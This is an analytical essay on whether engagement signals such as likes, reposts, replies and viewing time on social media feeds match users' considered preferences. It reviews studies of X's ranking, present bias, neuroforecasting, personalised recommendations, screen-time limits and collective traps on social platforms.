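In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) estimated considered preference differently and also looked at what people did. In September and October 2024, 715 US users of X completed a questionnaire about their values. It was based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists 19 values, such as caring, tradition and the security of society. A browser extension collected each participant's "For You" feed, which X ranks, and the posts from the accounts they followed.

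The researchers then had to identify which values each post expressed, which people often disagree about. One reader may see a post about border control as concern for security, and another as a wish to dominate. The researchers therefore used a language model that they had trained on human judgements and designed to allow for differences between raters. For each value, they estimated whether a post from a followed account was more or less likely to reach the "For You" feed if it expressed that value.

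They compared these estimates with each person's own values using a rank correlation. For someone who puts caring first and tradition last, a correlation of 1 means that X's ranking boosts caring most and tradition least, with the other 17 values also in that person's order. A correlation of −1 means the order is exactly reversed, and a correlation of about 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The table gives the averages.

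| What the researchers compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that the ranking boosted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values that the ranking boosted, second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values that users thought it boosted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts people liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts people reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
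| Values in posts people replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, but the ranking placed posts from those accounts higher when they matched less well. Across all participants, the correlation between their values and those the ranking boosted was weak, at −0.15, and for Republicans it was close to zero in both studies. Participants also thought the ranking matched their values better than it did.

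The ranking boosted posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and demoted those that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature. Epstein and colleagues describe estimating these effects across users, not separately for each one. The negative correlation therefore probably means that X boosted a common set of values that many participants ranked low. It does not show that X identified each person's values and then promoted posts that expressed the opposite.

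Likes and reposts matched people's values for both parties, but what people replied to was almost unrelated to their values. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone designing a feed, because it suggests that the gap between engagement and values depends heavily on which kind of engagement the platform counts. The correlations for replies are too close to zero to support the stronger claim that people reply to the opposite of what they value.

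The evidence about replies is also thin. The researchers recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours, which gave them data on 31,536 views by 1,023 people. Only 149 of those people liked, reposted or replied to a post whose values the researchers had labelled, and they did so 961 times in total. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies across both parties. More data could easily change the contrast between −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. The larger contrast between reposts and replies is more believable, but it also needs a bigger study.

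Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain why X's ranking matches users' values poorly. On their account, Democrats see many posts that clash with their values and reply to argue with them. X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, so these replies lead it to show them more such posts. Republicans would be less affected because the posts they reply to fit their values slightly better. The researchers cite Twitter's weights from 2023, which may have changed by autumn 2024.

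Replies can't easily account for the whole mismatch. Among Republicans, the values in posts that people liked, reposted and replied to all correlated positively with their own, yet the ranking's correlation in the main study was slightly negative. Among Democrats, the ranking's correlation was more negative than the one for replies, so even a feed that ranked posts only by predicted replies might not match their values that badly. The researchers may have had too few replies to detect a stronger mismatch, since random error tends to pull such correlations towards zero. Another possible explanation is that the model learns from the whole platform. Posts' total likes and reposts matched participants' values less well than participants' own likes and reposts did, and they matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. X may also have favoured some posts for reasons unrelated to engagement.

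The study was observational, and the researchers didn't change how much a reply counted or which posts people saw. They therefore cannot show that replies caused the mismatch, and they say future work must test this directly. Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't know why the pattern was stronger for Democrats. X might have more right-wing content, or Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

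Some accounts of the research go further than the data. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that disagreeable posts draw more engagement than agreeable ones, but the paper itself does not show this for engagement as a whole. Most engagement was likes and reposts, which went more to posts that matched users' own values.

The researchers also didn't measure emotion. A post can express a value that someone ranks low without making her angry, such as a photograph of a village parade seen by a person who cares little about tradition. And an angry post about cruelty to animals may match the values of everyone who shares it. The results are therefore evidence about whether engagement departs from considered preference, but they can't show that emotion is the reason.

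### Earlier evidence from news and Facebook

Researchers had noticed a similar gap in people's choice of news. For *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames* (2014), Trussler and Soroka recorded which stories people selected in a laboratory and surveyed them about what kinds of news they wanted. People interested in politics were more likely to select negative stories. The European Journalism Observatory, summarizing the research, concluded that people who say in a survey that they want less negative news do not necessarily choose less of it.

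Trussler and Soroka used their results to argue that the news is negative partly because audiences want it to be, and not only because of journalists' habits. Critics of social media draw almost the opposite lesson from the same kind of gap between what people select and what they say they want. We can't tell from the experiment whether the survey answers are misleading or the selections are lapses. People may also have been answering two different questions. Someone may wish the news were less bleak in general and still think she ought to read today's report of a flood. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their opinion of each tweet.

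Zuckerberg (2018) wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that, according to Facebook's research, people engaged more with a post on average the closer it came to breaking the company's rules, wherever the company drew the line. He said this happened "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He did not think the pattern was unique to social media, because sensational content had also drawn audiences to cable news and tabloids.

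Zuckerberg was Facebook's chief executive, and a company has little reason to invent a finding that makes its main measure of success look bad. He also rightly compared people's behaviour with their later opinions of the same content. But he gave no figures for how many people disliked what they had engaged with or how much engagement rose, and he did not separate comments from clicks or likes. His claim covers only posts near the limit of what Facebook allowed, which may be a small part of what most people see. Some of these posts probably attract attention because they are sexual or shocking rather than because they cause anger.

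People can also enjoy something and later think it was a poor use of their time. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) reports an experiment with two sets of recommendations, one based on what people actually wanted and one on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose items from the first set and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

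This complicates the picture of someone giving in to an angry post she hates. A reader who picks a sensational opinion piece over a balanced report may enjoy it, and would say so if a researcher asked whether she liked it. A gap between what she chose and what she values would appear only if the researcher asked whether it was worth her time. Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted to see similar tweets, which falls somewhere between those two questions, so their audit may have missed cases in which people wanted a tweet but still thought poorly of it.

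### Which signals match considered preference

Reposts appear to reflect what people value best, followed by likes. In the 2024 data, the posts people reposted matched their values better than the accounts they followed did, at least among Democrats. In Milli, Belli and Hardt's earlier model, a retweet also ranked above a reply as a sign of what people value. The two studies used different evidence of value, which makes their agreement more convincing.

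People may repost what they want to be known for supporting, and they may answer questionnaires about their values with the same aim. The match between reposts and stated values would then partly reflect a consistent public image. A feed based on likes and reposts could also satisfy its users' stated preferences and still be hostile. Posts that mention political opponents attract many shares, and participants in the Twitter audit said they wanted plenty of tweets that attacked the other side.

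Replies are the least reliable signal of the three, because people reply both to agree and to argue. Arguing can be a considered choice, as when someone who cares about fairness decides that an unfair post deserves an answer. She values having replied but may not want ten more posts like that one tomorrow, so it would be a mistake to treat her reply as a request for them. A platform could make fewer such mistakes if it could tell friendly replies from hostile ones, whereas lowering the weight of all replies would also discount the grateful ones.

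Clicks and choices between stories are also imperfect evidence of what people value. People choose negative news that they say they want less of, and enjoyable items that they later rate as a poorer use of time. These results show that a click can record interest or temptation, and that a platform can't tell which from the click alone. They don't show that most clicks are mistakes.

Viewing time is the hardest form of engagement to judge, although platforms rely on it heavily. Twitter's ranking increased the time people spent but barely increased the share of tweets they wanted. Because this result compares whole feeds, it doesn't show whether people linger on the posts they value least. To find out, researchers would have to record how long each person spent on a post and then ask them how much they valued it, which neither the Twitter audit nor the study of values on X did.

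## Why would a quick response carry more emotion than a considered one?

Engagement could reflect emotion more than considered preference does, for at least three reasons. People often respond to posts quickly, before they have thought about them. They also give immediate rewards more weight than they would if they were planning ahead. And platforms combine the responses of many people, which could preserve the feelings people share and cancel out the considerations that differ from person to person.

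Speed, timing and averaging could all play a part, but each explanation leads to a different prediction. If speed is the cause, slower actions should match considered preference better. If timing is the cause, people should choose differently when they choose in advance, however long they take to decide. If averaging is the cause, emotion should count for more in the combined data than in one person's behaviour.

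### Choosing quickly

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an algorithm becomes more biased when it learns from rushed choices. It studied people's bias towards their own group, but the same reasoning applies to emotion. Stereotypes and gut responses act fast, so they should influence a quick choice more than a slow one.

Researchers showed 981 people film recommendations, three at a time, and asked them to pick four films. Each recommendation carried a stranger's name, assigned at random, that suggested a race and gender. Rushed participants had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Rushed participants favoured films recommended by someone of their own race or gender by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the others.

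The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and used both to rank the 42 films for the same people. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 places above the rest, compared with about one place for the other algorithm.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, rushing did not make choices more biased. The men favoured their own group by 0.8 points when unrushed and by 0.5 points when rushed, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithm trained on rushed choices was again more biased, with a bias of 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unrushed choices. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm averages away much of the noise in individual choices, so it can show a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves.

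That could explain why both algorithms were biased, but not why the algorithm trained on rushed choices was more biased, even though rushed people were no more biased than others. The difference may have been due to chance. If one set of training choices happens to favour own-group films slightly more, averaging does not remove that difference, and the algorithm repeats it in every ranking. The second experiment is therefore weak evidence that speed matters.

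A larger experiment could settle the point. Agan (2025), in a registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, planned to recruit 3,200 white men and compare unrushed choices with choices made under a five-minute or one-minute limit. The team included the shorter limit because they did not know how quickly people must choose before their choices become automatic. The entry, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

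Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 items in their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those from friends of the user's own race ranked 1.2 places higher. The researchers found no such advantage in Facebook's friend suggestions, People You May Know. Among 200 users in India, posts from friends of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, ranked 1.1 places higher in the same comparison. The researchers again detected no advantage in the friend suggestions, but the Indian sample was too small to rule out one of up to 0.8 places.

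The pattern fits the speed explanation, because users in a separate survey said they thought harder about adding a friend than about interacting with a post. But the two systems also differ in other ways. The News Feed can draw on past contact between friends, whereas a user may have had little or no contact with a suggested friend. The ratings weren't quite comparable either, because users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them and suggested friends by how familiar they were. A user may know someone well and not want to add them as a friend.

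The audit also compares behaviour with stated preference more directly. The researchers recorded the recent activity of 102 users, and 60% of the posts these users had reacted to or commented on came from their own racial group. The figure was 45% for the posts that users in the audit most wanted to see. Some of this gap comes from the feed itself, because people can only react to what they see, and own-group posts made up 51% of the feed's top ten posts. The comparison is also inexact because the posts people had reacted to were not necessarily the ones they rated.

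In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference barely reduced attacks on the reader's political opponents, so asking people what they want may reduce one kind of group bias but not another.

Replies are harder for the speed explanation to account for. Writing a reply takes longer than tapping "like", and Agan and colleagues class commenting on a TikTok video as less automatic than letting it play. If slower actions were better evidence of considered preference, replies should match people's values better than likes do. Epstein and colleagues found the opposite on X, although they had few replies to go on. The explanation could still hold if the decision to reply is fast even when the writing is slow, but then a platform couldn't tell how considered an action was from how long it took.

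### Choosing for now

People also choose differently for now than for later, even when they have plenty of time to think. Economists attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight. Suppose a documentary offers 2 units of enjoyment on the night and 8 units of lasting benefit, while an action film offers 7 and 1, and a viewer counts anything in the future at half its value. If she is choosing a film for next week, she halves all four numbers and prefers the documentary, by 5 to 4. If she is choosing for tonight, she halves only the lasting benefits and prefers the action film, by 7.5 to 6. Other economists describe the same conflict as two selves competing for control, an idea close to the two-system models that researchers have since applied to browsing.

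In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for this pattern in the records of Quickflix, an Australian mail-order DVD rental company. Their data covered 101,545 rentals by 4,474 people over four months in 2006. Customers listed the films they wanted in advance, kept up to three at home and paid no late fees, so they chose their rentals ahead of time but could decide in the moment which one to watch.

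The researchers scored each film on a scale from "want" (mostly immediate value) to "should" (mostly long-term value). They had ratings from 145 volunteers for 500 of the films, and used features such as genre and age to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue.

Customers kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation closer it was to the "should" end. At the extremes, the researchers' model predicts that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a war documentary from 1942, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers who rented two films in succession also reversed the order, returning the second one first, 13.3% of the time if the first was more of a "should" and 11.3% of the time if it was more of a "want".

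These effects are small, though the method may understate them. The film features explained less than half of the variation in the volunteers' ratings, so many films probably had inaccurate scores. And in some pairs the second film must have arrived after the customer had watched the first, so she could not reverse the order.

Some customers might also have been planning sensibly, keeping a serious film for the rare evening when they were in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues reasoned that people with a good reason to wait would keep doing so, while procrastinators might learn to stop with experience. Customers who had rented more films did delay the serious ones less, and the effect was more than a third smaller for someone with one SD more rentals than average. In a separate survey of 121 people who had returned such films out of order, about 65% said the "want" film had been more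 appealing when the time came to choose, while 31% said they had been keeping the other one for the right mood.

Milkman and colleagues also review earlier studies with similar findings. In a laboratory experiment by Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), people chose more "want" films to watch immediately than to watch later. Oster and Scott Morton (2005) found some sign of the same tendency in magazine prices. Relative to the price of a single copy, subscriptions cost more for worthy magazines than for tempting ones, as we would expect if people value worthy reading more when they buy it ahead of time.

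People using a feed are always choosing what to see now, whereas people answering a survey about whether they want more posts of some kind are choosing what to see later. A user could think equally hard about both choices and still answer differently, so this difference in timing can produce a gap between engagement and stated preference even when people respond equally quickly. It would also explain the earlier experiment in which people enjoyed the recommendations that matched their actual wants but later felt they had spent their time less well.

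It is less clear that timing favours emotion. Some researchers call "want" options "affect-rich" and "should" options "affect-poor", but the volunteers in the DVD study rated how soon a film's value would come, not how emotional the film was. The rentals don't follow a clear emotional pattern either. With other features held equal, customers kept dramas slightly longer than other films and returned comedies slightly sooner, while horror films showed no clear difference. A drama can be at least as moving as a comedy, so people may simply have wanted something light that evening.

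Present bias also explains the appeal of pleasant content better than the appeal of content that makes people angry, because anger is not obviously enjoyable. People may enjoy feeling indignant or get some satisfaction from answering back, but the studies of films and magazines did not test that.

### Averaging over people

Even if everyone chose slowly and with the future in mind, combining their responses could give emotion more weight. The argument for this starts from the affect-integration-motivation framework, a theory of how the brain makes decisions. In this theory, a person's first response to something she might choose is quick and emotional. Pleasant excitement goes with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, and unpleasant excitement with activity in the anterior insula. Next, the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, combines this response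 with other considerations, such as memories, circumstances and how long she would have to wait. The result motivates her to approach the thing or avoid it, and then she acts.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, propose that the early emotional response is much the same across people, while the later considerations vary. They write the value of an option as a sum:

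$$U_{io} = V_{ao} + V_{io}$$

Here *U*ᵢₒ is the value of option *o* to person *i*, *V*ₐₒ is the part that people share, and *V*ᵢₒ is the part specific to that person.

Suppose the individual part varies four times as much as the shared part (in terms of variance), and that one person's individual part is unrelated to anyone else's. In the average response of *n* people, the shared part then explains this much of the variation between options:

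$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/n}$$

Reactions that people share account for 20% of the variation in one person's responses to videos, 71% in an average over ten people, and 96% in an average over 100. The share rises even though no individual's response changes. One person likes a video because it shows her home town, another dislikes it because the narrator sounds like his old boss, and with enough people these personal reasons cancel out, leaving the reaction that nearly everyone has.

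The shared part could just as well be usefulness as emotion, since everyone in a city wants to know that the trains have stopped running. Averaging favours emotion only if people's feelings are more alike than their considered judgements.

The cancelling also depends on the individual parts being unrelated. Suppose the 100 people are all students, and a quarter of the variance in their individual parts comes from tastes common to students. Averaging over the students doesn't remove those tastes, so the part students share with the wider population explains only 49% of the variation in their average response, instead of 96%.

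### Forecasting from brain activity

To test the theory, Genevsky and colleagues asked whether a few people's brain activity could forecast what a much larger group would choose. In one experiment, 37 people in a brain scanner decided whether to give money to 36 documentary projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. One decision, picked at random, was carried out. Another 2,956 people saw the same projects online, two at a time, and said which they preferred. In the other experiment, 40 people in the scanner watched 32 nature and science videos from YouTube and could skip each one after a few seconds. Another 992 people watched the first 15 seconds of each video online and said whether they would keep watching.

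The table shows how well each measure from the scanned group forecast an option's popularity online. A value of 0.66 means an option one SD higher on that measure was 0.66 SD more popular. One model included both brain regions, and a separate model used the scanned group's choices.

| Measure from the scanned group | Crowdfunding | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens activity | 0.66 | 0.51 |
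| Medial prefrontal activity | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| Their own choices | 0.32 | −0.07 |

Only the values for the nucleus accumbens were statistically significant. For crowdfunding, the model with the two brain regions explained 25% of the variation in popularity, while the scanned people's own choices explained 10%. For videos, the figures were 22% and less than 1%.

The choices had some predictive value. For crowdfunding they fell just short of statistical significance, and they forecast the preferences of the quarter of the online sample most similar to the scanned group in age, education and other characteristics, but not those of the least similar quarter. Forecasts from nucleus accumbens activity worked about equally well for both quarters, as the theory predicts if that activity reflects something most people share.

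The scanned people's responses were also more alike in that region than in the medial prefrontal cortex. On a scale where 1 means identical responses, the figures were 0.44 versus 0.27 for crowdfunding and 0.41 versus 0.20 for videos. This is the closest the research comes to showing that people's feelings are more alike than their considered judgements, although the differences are modest for such small groups.

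But averaging alone cannot explain why the choices forecast so poorly, because the choices were averaged too. Under the assumptions of the example above, the shared part would explain 89% of the variation in the average choice of 32 people, so their choices should have predicted everyone else's well. Either the scanned group had tastes in common that the online groups lacked, or the two groups were answering different questions. For instance, the scanned group accepted or rejected crowdfunding projects one at a time, while the online group compared them in pairs.

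In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned the brains of 30 people while they considered 36 Kickstarter projects whose outcomes were not yet known. Activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted what each person chose. But only activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects would reach their funding targets weeks later, and the participants' own choices did not. The researchers found the same pattern in a second group of 32 people with a new set of projects.

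Tong, Yavuz Acikalin and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study with YouTube videos in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*. Activity at the start of a video, in brain regions linked to anticipating pleasant or unpleasant events, forecast how often and for how long people watched it on the site. Activity earlier, when participants chose whether to watch, did not forecast viewing time. According to Stanford University's *Stanford researchers find our brains are powerful*, participants' behaviour also forecast how long others would watch, but only the brain measures forecast a video's popularity.

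These studies provide less support than the same number of independent studies would, because the 2025 paper reused brain scans from the earlier crowdfunding and video research and compared them with new online samples. It therefore shows that the forecasts extend to other audiences, but not that they would work with scans from different people.

### From the scanner to the feed

The samples were also small. After exclusions, 32 and 33 people remained in the 2025 analyses, and because the researchers were forecasting the popularity of projects and videos, each model had only 36 or 32 data points. Estimates from so little data can easily be too high. *Your Brain on the Movies*, a study of responses to film trailers, mentions earlier work by Boksem and Smidts in which measures of the brain's electrical activity explained less than 2% of the variation in a film's success. That work used a different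 technique, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that brain measures won't always forecast as well as they did here.

Activity in a brain region is also only indirect evidence of emotion. The nucleus accumbens responds when people expect many kinds of reward, including money. If it responds to a video, the viewer may be excited, or she may have recognised within seconds that the video is good. In the second case, the shared part would be an early judgement of quality, and a platform that favoured it would be helping its users.

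If the activity does reflect emotion, the emotion is mostly pleasant. In the YouTube study, videos did better when activity rose in the nucleus accumbens and fell in the anterior insula, which suggests that people watched what they looked forward to and avoided what made them uneasy. This doesn't support the idea that angry posts spread because everyone shares the anger, though none of these studies included hostile political posts. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that the insula might matter more where people are trying to avoid something bad, as when they buy insurance.

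The choices in the scanner don't count as considered preferences either. Participants saw each crowdfunding project for eight seconds and then had four seconds to answer. *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much higher standard, namely what people would choose if they used their best judgement and all the information available at the time. The brain studies compare one quick response with another that comes a few seconds later. They may show which of the two is more widely shared, but they can't show that either departs from what people value on reflection. The film experiments by Agan and colleagues have the same limitation to a lesser degree, since even the unrushed participants had only 15 minutes to choose four films.

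The averaging argument also fits a list that is the same for everyone, such as a newspaper's most-emailed articles, better than a personal feed, because a platform with plenty of data about someone can learn her individual tastes as well as those she shares with others. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* describes an experiment by Su, Zhou and colleagues (2021), who scanned the brains of 30 TikTok users as they watched videos from their own feeds and videos that the app recommends to new users. The personal videos produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a set of brain regions that includes the medial prefrontal cortex and tends to be active when people think about themselves. A personal feed may therefore engage some of the individual considerations that averaging would cancel out.

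Personalisation is never complete, though, because a platform has little data about a new user or a new post and has to rely on how similar people responded to similar posts. Agan and colleagues point out that this pooling can spread some users' biases to others, and the same could happen with emotional reactions. If averaging accounts for much of the gap between engagement and considered preference, feeds should match people's stated preferences better as a platform gathers more data about them. An audit could test this by comparing new users with people who have used the same platform for years.

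## Is what people say a better guide than what they do?

A gap between engagement and survey answers doesn't show which of the two is wrong. There is a good case for trusting the behaviour, although critics of feeds usually trust the answers. The best evidence against trusting behaviour comes from experiments in which people had money or access to their own apps at stake.

### The case for behaviour

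Someone who spends forty minutes on a feed gives up forty minutes of something else, but she gives up nothing by telling a researcher that she would rather have read about climate policy. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, similarly summarises older research on people as showing that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while observed choices involve real trade-offs.

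Survey questions are also hypothetical, and people answer them out of context. A person filling in a questionnaire at her desk may not know what she will want on the train home, when she is tired and would like to see something silly. Her behaviour on the train reflects that tiredness.

Platforms also have far more data on behaviour than on stated preferences, since few people would fill in a questionnaire like the Twitter audit's every day. Most don't volunteer their preferences either. According to *Compass* (2026), a paper on feeds that ask users to reflect as they scroll, only a small fraction of users build a custom feed on platforms that let them. A platform that relied on explicit requests would have to use those of an unusual minority to guess what everyone else wanted.

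Even people who state their interests may describe them too broadly. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with what they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But on average, a reader's three most-clicked categories made up only 26% of the weight in that reader's profile. The average match between stated interests and clicks was 0.45, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical proportions).

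The profiles captured readers' main interests but not the range of what they read from day to day, which the paper does not treat as a failure. Comparing the profiles with what people read can't show which is the better record, though. A reader who lists science as an interest but clicks on crime stories may have described her interests badly, or she may have been shown a lot of crime stories.

### What personalised ranking gains people

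In online shopping, rankings that learn from people's behaviour seem to do them a fair amount of good, which suggests that behaviour there is not a poor guide to what people want. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) reports an experiment in which a large retailer showed some customers a personalised ranking and others a uniform list of bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more. The researchers then modelled how customers search to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay. They concluded that the personalised ranking raised it substantially, although the retailer also gave some weight to its own profits.

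Other work supports this with some reservations. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, note that the gains in the retail experiment were unevenly distributed. In simulations of hotel bookings, *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) found that a ranking with another aim gave consumers more than 70% of the gain they got from one designed to benefit them. Kaye also found that consumers gain from personalised hotel rankings, provided that hotels don't change their prices. Hotels might raise them, because a hotel that already appears first for the customers who like it has less reason to keep its prices low. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* found that personalised rankings can lead automated pricing systems to charge more.

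Estimates of consumer surplus assume that people buy what they value. They show that ranking helps people get more of what they choose, but they can't show that people chose well. The assumption is fairly safe for a kettle, which the buyer pays for, waits for and can often return. It is less safe for a feed, where the next post is free and arrives before the user has decided whether she wants it.

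Netflix lies between the two, since people pay a monthly fee but nothing for each film. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the viewing of two million US users choosing from about 7,000 titles. They estimated that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular ones to everyone, and by 4% if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier.

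They also asked why people who are recommended a title on Netflix are more likely to watch it than an average user would be without the recommendation. About 51% of the difference came from tastes the viewers already had, and only 7% from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The other 42% was because recommendations had more effect on the people Netflix picked to receive them. This suggests the system is good at finding people who will respond, but they might respond because the title suits them or because they find it hard to resist.

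Zielnicki and colleagues "refrain from making precise claims about the user value of personalized recommendations", which is notable because five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it. They model a recommendation as a bonus that makes a title more attractive, without specifying whether it informs people about quality or puts the title in front of them. They do argue that engagement is associated with staying subscribed, which should also reflect some benefit to users.

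### Limits people set on their own use

People who think they use their phones too much can do something about it, and that is behaviour too. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 for *Digital Addiction* and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day in total on the apps the study covered, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

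The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the following day, so participants had to choose it in advance. When someone reached her limit, the app closed. Depending on which version of the limits she had, she could then give herself more time immediately, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group set limits stricter than their previous use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than people without the feature. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, though people whose behaviour always matched their plans would have no reason to pay for it.

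In a separate treatment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, so people valued many of those hours at less than $2.50. This weakens the argument that time spent shows how much people value something. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes less a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less a day over the three weeks after that, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

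Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. They estimated that figure with a model, whereas they measured the 22 minutes (16%). The model gives a higher figure because of habit. Using an app less today makes it less tempting tomorrow, so the reductions build up over time. The model also relies on assumptions about how fast habits fade and how use responds to price. The measured figure is therefore safer, although alternative assumptions mostly gave estimates above 31%.

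Participants may have set limits to please the researchers. The surveys guided them through the process and encouraged them to match their limits to the screen time they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. But a wish to please is less likely to explain keeping a limit for weeks after the last survey. Participants also compared the payments for using their phones less with a fixed sum, and 24% valued the payments more highly because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

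People vary widely around the average. In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, so for them time spent may be a reasonable guide to what they want.

People can also benefit from something they use too much. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, but it cites estimates that a single platform gives them between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year.

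### Staying because everyone else does

Researchers often estimate the value of a platform by asking how much they would have to pay someone to leave it while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this method can make a platform seem valuable to its users even when they wish it did not exist. In 2023, they made more than 1,000 US college students three kinds of offer, each involving four weeks off TikTok or Instagram. The table gives the average response of people who used the platform.

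| Offer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone while others stay | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| Leave when all other participating students have also been offered money to leave | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves, including the respondent | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The offers could have real consequences, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully. The researchers said they would carry out the group deactivation if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

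The first and third rows are consistent because they compare using the platform with different alternatives. Suppose a student's answers match the TikTok averages, and set the value to her of nobody on campus having the app at zero. Using TikTok when everyone else does is then worth −$24 to her. Since she would need $55 to leave while the others stay, being off it alone must be worth −$79. She uses the app because being the only one off it would be worse, and the conventional measure counts that $55 difference as a benefit.

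This differs from giving in to an impulse. A student with a self-control problem uses TikTok more than she planned to, and a limit on her own phone would help her. The trapped student can think about her choice for a week, with perfect self-control, and still keep her account, because leaving alone would make her worse off. She benefits only if others leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that such traps can arise even when everyone is fully rational.

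Some students may have both problems. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief, reports why people kept using a platform that they wished they and others could leave. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, which 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave. Fewer mentioned addiction.

Surveys can miss the trap too. If a platform asked the student whether she wanted to see more posts like the one her friends were discussing, she might sincerely say yes. Her answer would match her behaviour, and neither would show that she would prefer a campus without the app. A better ranking signal can't fix this by itself, because her complaint is about how many people use the platform.

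The students may have had other reasons for wanting everyone to leave, such as hostility to technology companies or irritation at friends who stare at their phones. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps and found that people valued the apps' existence highly. This shows that the method doesn't make every product look unwanted. It is less helpful for ruling out a dislike of TikTok in particular, since few people resent a friend for using a map app.

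The result is also weaker for Instagram, where 46% of users would pay for everyone to leave, compared with 60% of TikTok users. Only about half of the people who started the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study, so the participants may have been unusually willing to give up the platforms.

### Does reflection deserve the last word?

Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features from engaging ones by what users would choose in advance. Autoplay is addictive if people use it but would rather not have it when they plan their week, and merely engaging if they enjoy it and would want to allow themselves more. This definition gives people's preferences when planning priority over their preferences when watching, which needs some justification.

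One reason is that the planner can consider the whole week, including how tired she will be after staying up late. She may also know things that she doesn't act on. Before the payments for using less began, Allcott and colleagues asked participants to predict their later use, with a reward for accuracy. People correctly predicted that they would still use less after the payments ended, so they understood that their use was a habit. If they had acted on that knowledge, they would have cut down before the payments began, to make the paid weeks easier. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take habit fully into account. At least in this case, asking people what they expected provided information that was missing from their behaviour.

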